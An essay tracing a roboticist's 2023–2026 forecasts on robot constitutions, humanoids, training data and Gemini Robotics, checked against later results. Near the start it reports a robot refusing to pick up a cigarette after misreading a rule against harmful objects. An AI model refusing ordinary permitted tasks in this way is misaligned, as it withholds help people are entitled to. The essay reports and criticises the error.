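The constitution's rules had a much larger effect. Ahn and colleagues set up scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, including sharp objects, lifelike toy animals and people. Without the constitution, only 5 of the 34 tasks that passed the filter were safe and feasible, compared with 25 of 30 when it was used both to propose and to filter tasks. In more ordinary scenes, the filter caught 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks but also rejected 28 acceptable ones. The 14 it missed all went to teleoperators, who refused to do them.

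Gopalakrishnan gave an example of a model misreading a rule. The team had told the robot not to interact with anything harmful, and it declined to pick up a cigarette because cigarettes are harmful. The mistake was safe but unhelpful. She said the robots' problems came from not being capable enough in new situations, and that they weren't smart enough to work around the rules.

She said that prompting alone, however complicated, "is not going to guarantee safety". People kept the robots in sight, and conventional software limited their speed and force and prevented collisions. She considered long-term safety unsolved, because older methods assumed known maps and tight physical limits, while a household robot would also need limits based on meaning. In 2025 Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind released ASIMOV, a benchmark built partly from hospital injury reports that tests whether models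 recognise undesirable robot behaviour. A model given their best automatically generated constitution agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than when it was given rules written by people.

### Humanoids or specialised machines

Gopalakrishnan told The Cognitive Revolution that roboticists could argue all day about humanoids, but she firmly believed there would be more of them. As in 2023, her main reasons were that human surroundings suit human bodies and that a robot shaped like a person could learn more from human video. A robot with one arm, she added, can't easily hold a fridge door open while taking something out. She said few advanced humanoids existed because nobody had found a way to make them useful, and that made it harder to develop software for them. She accepted that they would have to become cheaper and that weight and battery life would limit them.

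Xiao thought the question was open. He pointed out that homes already contain specialised machines, including refrigerators, toasters, microwaves and dishwashers, and that people don't replace them with one machine that does everything at an average level. Gopalakrishnan agreed that specialised robots made sense where a job demanded extreme reliability.

His examples don't rule out the robot she had in mind, because someone still has to clear the table and load the dishwasher. Her own comparison with English and Chinese is a bigger problem for part of her case. If a model can easily transfer skills between different bodies, a robot doesn't need to resemble a person as closely to learn from human video. Open X-Embodiment can't settle this, because it tested transfer only between fairly similar arms. Her argument from human surroundings doesn't depend on skill transfer, although two arms on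 wheels would be enough for the fridge.

### Whether digital and physical AI would arrive together

Eric Jang left Google's robotics group in 2022 to lead AI at 1X, a humanoid robot company. In March 2024 he argued that general AI for software and general AI for robots would arrive at roughly the same time. A robot that flips a switch can't be sure the light came on, and software that orders a taxi or deals with customers faces similar uncertainty. Both need to store their experience, judge how confident they should be, predict the results of an action and learn from what happens. Jang reasoned that if the engineering problems are the same, the solutions should arrive together. He believed the hardware was ready and researchers had already published the necessary ideas.

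Gopalakrishnan agreed that the fields were converging and said that robotics was turning into embodied AI. But she thought robotics probably needed "a couple more breakthroughs" before it became an engineering problem that a company could solve by scaling up. Xiao agreed.

Jang and Gopalakrishnan also saw the data differently. Jang thought robotics had too many tokens, because robots record more video than a team can easily use, while language laboratories were running short of text. Gopalakrishnan was concerned with demonstrations of successful movements, which were still scarce. Robotics could share engineering problems with language modelling and still progress more slowly if it started with far less useful data. AutoRT's results supported her view at the time, since its robots had recorded plenty of video but few successes from a learned model.

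### From early 2023 to April 2024

Her view changed most clearly on algorithms. In early 2023 she told The Cognitive Revolution that her field had "more or less" worked out its algorithmic problems. By April 2024 she was asking for breakthroughs in specific areas. She thought actions were the weakest part of vision-language-action models, and she wanted to find out whether models could control robots by writing code instead. She also said that tasks requiring two arms or fine finger movements needed better ways of representing movement.

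She had also become more interested in models that need less data. In 2023 she had described building 50,000 robots as a question of money. In 2024 she still considered data a hard problem, but pointed out that a model that learns twice as efficiently needs half as much data. Learning to Learn Faster, a project she discussed, let people correct a robot in ordinary speech during the day and retrained its language model on those conversations overnight. She compared this with skiing, which she found easier after a night's sleep.

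Other views stayed the same. In both interviews she said that the number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to the number of people recording them, and that robots should eventually have roughly human bodies. She warned about prompting more explicitly in 2024, but she had already described separate collision controls in 2023. She had also said in 2023 that the web held little data on actions, and RT-2 gave her experimental evidence for this.

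In 2023 she expected household robots to do chores within the decade. She sounded more cautious in 2024, when she said reliable and safe general-purpose robots were "still some time away" and that companies had yet to work out the business side. These statements don't conflict with her earlier prediction. When Labenz asked whether he should expect a Google robot in his home, she declined to speak for the company.

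## What she has said since 2025 and how her forecasts have fared

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models of 2025 built on a much stronger general model than RT-2 had. Gopalakrishnan and Xiao discussed them with Labenz that spring in Cognitive Revolution's *Gemini Robotics*. She thought robots' reasoning was advancing much faster than their movement, because it could borrow from general research on images and language. Reasoning was probably close to commercial use, but researchers were still working out how to represent actions and how much more data would help with movement.

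In the episode, Xiao placed robotics between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, referring only to the technology and not to how widely people used it. Labenz's introduction attributed the comparison to Gopalakrishnan. She doubted that robots would have a moment like the launch of ChatGPT, which anyone with a phone could try. People need a robot to try a robot's model, but few will want one until the models are good, and the models need data from robots in use. She expected companies to spend 2025 and 2026 moving robots out of controlled laboratories and into harder settings.

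That has begun to happen, mostly in factories and warehouses. Her older forecasts have fared less evenly.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One model will both plan and move (2023) | Not yet; Google DeepMind still pairs two |
| Large models will eventually run on the robot itself (2023) | A smaller action model does |
| Robots with different bodies will share skills (2023–24) | Largely right, including for some humanoids |
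| Two arms, then legs and five-fingered hands (2023) | Right about the bodies, less so about the order |
| Human video will teach robots to move (2023) | Early support, mostly from first-person video |
| Robots will do chores in homes within the decade (2023) | Still open |

### One model or two

Gemini Robotics is a pair of models. The first, Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning"), is a vision-language model with extra training in understanding physical space. It can point to a mug's handle or suggest where to grasp it. The second is a vision-language-action model that moves the robot. A large part of it runs on a remote server and takes about a quarter of a second to respond to a new view of the scene. A small part runs on the robot and sends commands 50 times a second, compared with about three movements a second for RT-1.

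Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, divided the work more clearly between a reasoning model and an action model (Google DeepMind, 2025). If someone asks a robot to sort rubbish according to local rules, the reasoning model looks up the rules online, examines the objects and decides which bin each one belongs in. It then gives the action model one step at a time in ordinary language. The action model writes out its own reasoning before it moves, and can break a long step into shorter ones.

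This resembles SayCan and RT-1 more than the single model Gopalakrishnan predicted in 2023, though both halves now come from Gemini and both can reason. In 2025 she still held to her prediction, saying that different abilities tend to come together in one model as models become more general. In her example, language models that could process sound directly picked up intonation and expression that had been hard to get by converting text to speech. She said that "even motion is intelligence" and thought a robot might lose something similar if separate models handled language, vision and movement.

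She also expected the merger to happen in stages, with spatial reasoning joining the main Gemini models before actions. The first stage is under way. In November 2026 Google DeepMind was using Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, to analyse robots' failures. But its product page for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the newest version, still describes a reasoning model and an action model, each with "a specialist role".

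Gopalakrishnan also said that the next job was to combine dexterity with generalisation, so that a robot could do delicate work with objects and instructions it hadn't practised. The 2025 robot could fold an origami fox, but only after extra training for that task, and its tests in unfamiliar conditions mostly involved picking things up and putting them down. The subtitle of her book with Imran, *Toward Embodied and General Intelligence in the Physical World*, refers to the same two aims.

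Her hope of running large models on the robot has come partly true. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes an action model that runs locally and derives from Gemma, Google's family of smaller models. Running locally matters for safety as well as speed because, as Gopalakrishnan pointed out in 2025, the internet connection might fail. She also said robots would always need dependable safety systems on board.

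### What new robot companies would have to build

Many companies had entered robotics by 2025. Gopalakrishnan thought their prospects depended on whether a general-purpose robot needs general intelligence. If it does, a company should start with the best general model and add movement to it. She said companies that had started by collecting robot actions were now adding spatial reasoning, and she expected them to add speech later. They would end up rebuilding something like Gemini, which only a few companies could afford.

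This conclusion suits her employer, but she rejected Labenz's suggestion that it meant total victory for big technology companies. She pointed to Cursor, a programming tool that had won users despite competition from Microsoft. Xiao added that a robot that only folds clothes or mows a lawn may not need a foundation model.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind released its new reasoning model to outside developers but limited the action models to selected partners. A small company can now pay to use the reasoning model for much of a robot's reasoning. To control the robot's movements, which Gopalakrishnan considered the slower half of the problem, the company still has to get Google's permission to use the action models, find another supplier or train its own model.

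### Humanoids and their hands

Gopalakrishnan argued in 2025 that hardware sets the limit on what AI can learn to do. Her team had moved from one-armed robots to ALOHA, a cheap pair of arms with grippers at a table, and she said the change had turned dexterity into a field of research. She expected humanoids to do the same for fingers, balance and memory. A fixed camera above a table covers the whole workspace, but a humanoid that turns its head away from a cup has to remember where the cup was or search for it again.

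Some researchers had told her that imitation learning would fail on humanoids because they have so many joints. By 2025 she thought it "just works" for single, narrow tasks, but that nobody yet knew how much data a humanoid would need to do many tasks. People who worked with humanoids told her the machines were always breaking down. She also said that controlling a humanoid may require a virtual-reality headset and a motion-capture suit, which add delay, whereas an ALOHA operator moves a matching pair of arms and the robot copies them. She said she needed better robot hands.

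Xiao agreed that humanoids were an excellent research problem. He doubted that they would be the first robots to reach large numbers of people, and didn't know whether the effort spent on them would delay useful robots in homes.

Google DeepMind's results from 2026 give each of them some support. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced the company's first model to control a whole humanoid. Earlier versions had controlled only the upper body. In one demonstration, Apollo 2, a robot made by the Texas company Apptronik, walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. Parada acknowledged that the robots still needed to move faster.

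Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2* gives the success rates for picking things up with the whole body, and Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives those for hands and grippers.

| Robot | Task | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, whole body | Pick up from a shelf / table / floor | 76 / 68 / 46 |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Unscrew / screw in a light bulb | 92 / 36 |
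| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44 |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Ziplock bag task | 40 |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Dustpan task | 32 |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | General picking and placing | 74 |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | Sort varied tools into kits | 79 |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 90 |

The hands and grippers did different tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of having fingers. But robots with hands failed more often than they succeeded on four of their five tasks, and those four are close to ordinary housework. For now, a company that wants reliable work has good reason to choose a simpler machine, as Xiao suggested.

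The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, improved on some tasks of this kind. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese report, compares it with an earlier model. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The older model's 0% with the dustpan doesn't match the 32% in July's results, so the two tests must have differed, which makes the gain since July hard to measure.

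Gopalakrishnan's group didn't adopt these types of robot in the order she had predicted in 2023. Its first two-armed robot was mounted on a table instead of on wheels, and its models controlled a humanoid's arms and hands before its legs.

### Moving skills between bodies

Her prediction that robots would share skills has fared better. Google DeepMind found that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could take tasks it had learned only on ALOHA and perform them on Apollo and a two-armed Franka robot. Open X-Embodiment had shown transfer only between fairly similar single-armed robots, so this was a much harder test of her comparison between robots and languages.

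In July 2026 Parada reported that the on-device model could adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The new robots differed considerably in shape, sensors and joints. Parada showed demonstrations but gave no success rates, and the model still needs examples for each new robot before it can control it. However, it makes trying a new body easier, which further weakens Gopalakrishnan's argument that robots should look human to learn from people.

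### The dispute over data

In 2025 Gopalakrishnan said, "Data is definitely a blocker." By then she was stressing the content of the data more than the amount. She thought a billion tokens of robots picking things off a conveyor belt would not produce general intelligence, and she wanted researchers to work out which examples add new abilities and then collect those. Xiao wanted a practical way to reach a trillion robot tokens, and thought real-world data was still more valuable than simulation.

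Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that video, simulation or teleoperation would soon make up the shortage of robot training data. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, he estimated that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots had no comparable dataset. He proposed using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work, then learning from the data they gathered on the job.

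His objection applies more to the "fire hose" that Gopalakrishnan wanted to build in 2023 than to her plan for releasing robots early, which also relied on paid work to supply data. By 2025 she had moved a little closer to him on method. She said she no longer saw a choice between building a robot from separate modules and training one model from images to actions, because work on each could improve the other.

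Since then, collection has sped up enormously. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI announced GEN-0, a model trained on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, and said that it was adding 10,000 hours a week. RT-1's dataset comes to about 600 hours, using Gopalakrishnan's estimate of 50 steps an episode and three steps a second:

130,000 episodes × 50 steps ÷ 3 steps a second ≈ 2.2 million seconds ≈ 600 hours

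GEN-0 therefore had about 450 times as much. Generalist found that the model's error in predicting the next action kept falling along a regular curve as the training data grew. This is much better evidence for her 2023 claim about scaling than RT-1's fivefold range was. However, the curve only tracks prediction error, and even a small error can make a robot drop a plate.

Goldberg's gap also remains very wide. If his estimate means non-stop reading, 100,000 years is about 877 million hours, and Generalist would need almost 1,700 years to record that much at 10,000 hours a week. Robots may need far fewer hours, since an hour of handling objects doesn't teach the same amount as an hour of reading, but nobody has yet shown how many they need.

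Gopalakrishnan's other answer was human video, and results since 2025 have been encouraging. In December 2025 researchers at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a model on robot data and first-person video of people doing tasks. Success roughly doubled in situations that only the human videos had covered, but the benefit appeared only when the model had already trained on a wide range of robot data. In 2026 EgoScale, a study led by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, used more than 20,000 hours of first-person video with estimates of how the hands moved. Prediction error again fell steadily as the amount of video grew, and training on the video improved a robot hand's success at dexterous tasks.

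These results support the part of her argument that robots can learn movement by watching, but not yet her basketball example. A head-mounted camera records the wearer's hands up close, from roughly where a robot's camera would be, while a televised game shows small figures from the side. Both projects also needed some robot data, as she had expected.

She thought simulation could help too, because it turns computing power into data. She expected video models to merge with simulators and generate realistic places for robots to practise. Google DeepMind has started to do something like this, as Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon can generate simulated training data from real scenes. The company also still collects real-world data. *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot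 ‘Robot Park’* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a site in Austin where Apptronik gathers such data for training humanoids with Google DeepMind.

### From a car factory to a home

In 2026, Apollo 2 picked loose metal brackets from bulk bins at two Mercedes-Benz factories, one in Kecskemét, Hungary, and the other in Sindelfingen, Germany. It took the brackets in the order the production line needed them and placed them in the right containers. The reasoning model tracked the progress of the job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate.

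The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as one success, which Gasgoo's account doesn't specify. If it was a single bracket, and errors were independent, a set of ten would be completely right only about two thirds of the time:

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

If it was a full container, one in 25 would still need correcting. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took, or whether the robot kept pace with the line.

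The robot had also trained for this particular job. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved its performance, and that little of the gain disappeared on the real production line. This is good evidence for Gopalakrishnan's 2025 claim that a robot can learn a narrow task from relatively few demonstrations if conditions stay much the same. In homes, however, nobody can spend weeks training a robot for each family's cupboards, and the objects in them change.

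Mercedes and its partners still call the project a proof of concept. The highest rating for robot capabilities in Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* requires commercial use with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality. Apollo hasn't demonstrated that at Mercedes, but it may soon get a larger trial. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) describes an agreement to put Apollo robots in the warehouses of GXO, a logistics company, over four years if trials succeed. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would record 112,000 hours a week, more than ten times Generalist's rate in 2025. Much of that would be the repetitive picking that Gopalakrishnan had warned about.

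In the 2025 interview she described two views among robot companies. One was to start in homes because they are difficult and would provide excellent data. The other was that homes might come last because they demand very safe robots at very low prices. She said the choice depended on how much risk a company would accept. She didn't take a side, repeat her forecast about homes or give a date.

Safety was one reason for caution. Labenz asked about the ASIMOV benchmark, where the models were right only about 80% of the time. Gopalakrishnan said that she and Xiao usually gave robots reasonable instructions, while the benchmark's creators were trying to make the models fail. In the laboratory, people watched the robots and could press an emergency stop. Xiao said the robots weren't ready to be left alone with Labenz's six-year-old.

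Some of these problems have become smaller. Parada reported that the reasoning model released in July 2026 was better at noticing people nearby and stopping the robot when they came too close. In November Google DeepMind tested models on hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for July's reasoning model. A home robot that resists harmful requests could still injure someone while carrying out a harmless one.

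Gopalakrishnan had praised 1X, the humanoid company where Jang worked, for designing motors that make accidental contact less harmful. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. It proposed having human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it couldn't yet do alone. This resembles the plan she outlined in 2023 for releasing robots before they are finished. Her forecast will come true in more than a few homes only if robots rarely need that help and families accept a stranger seeing inside their home when the robots do need it.
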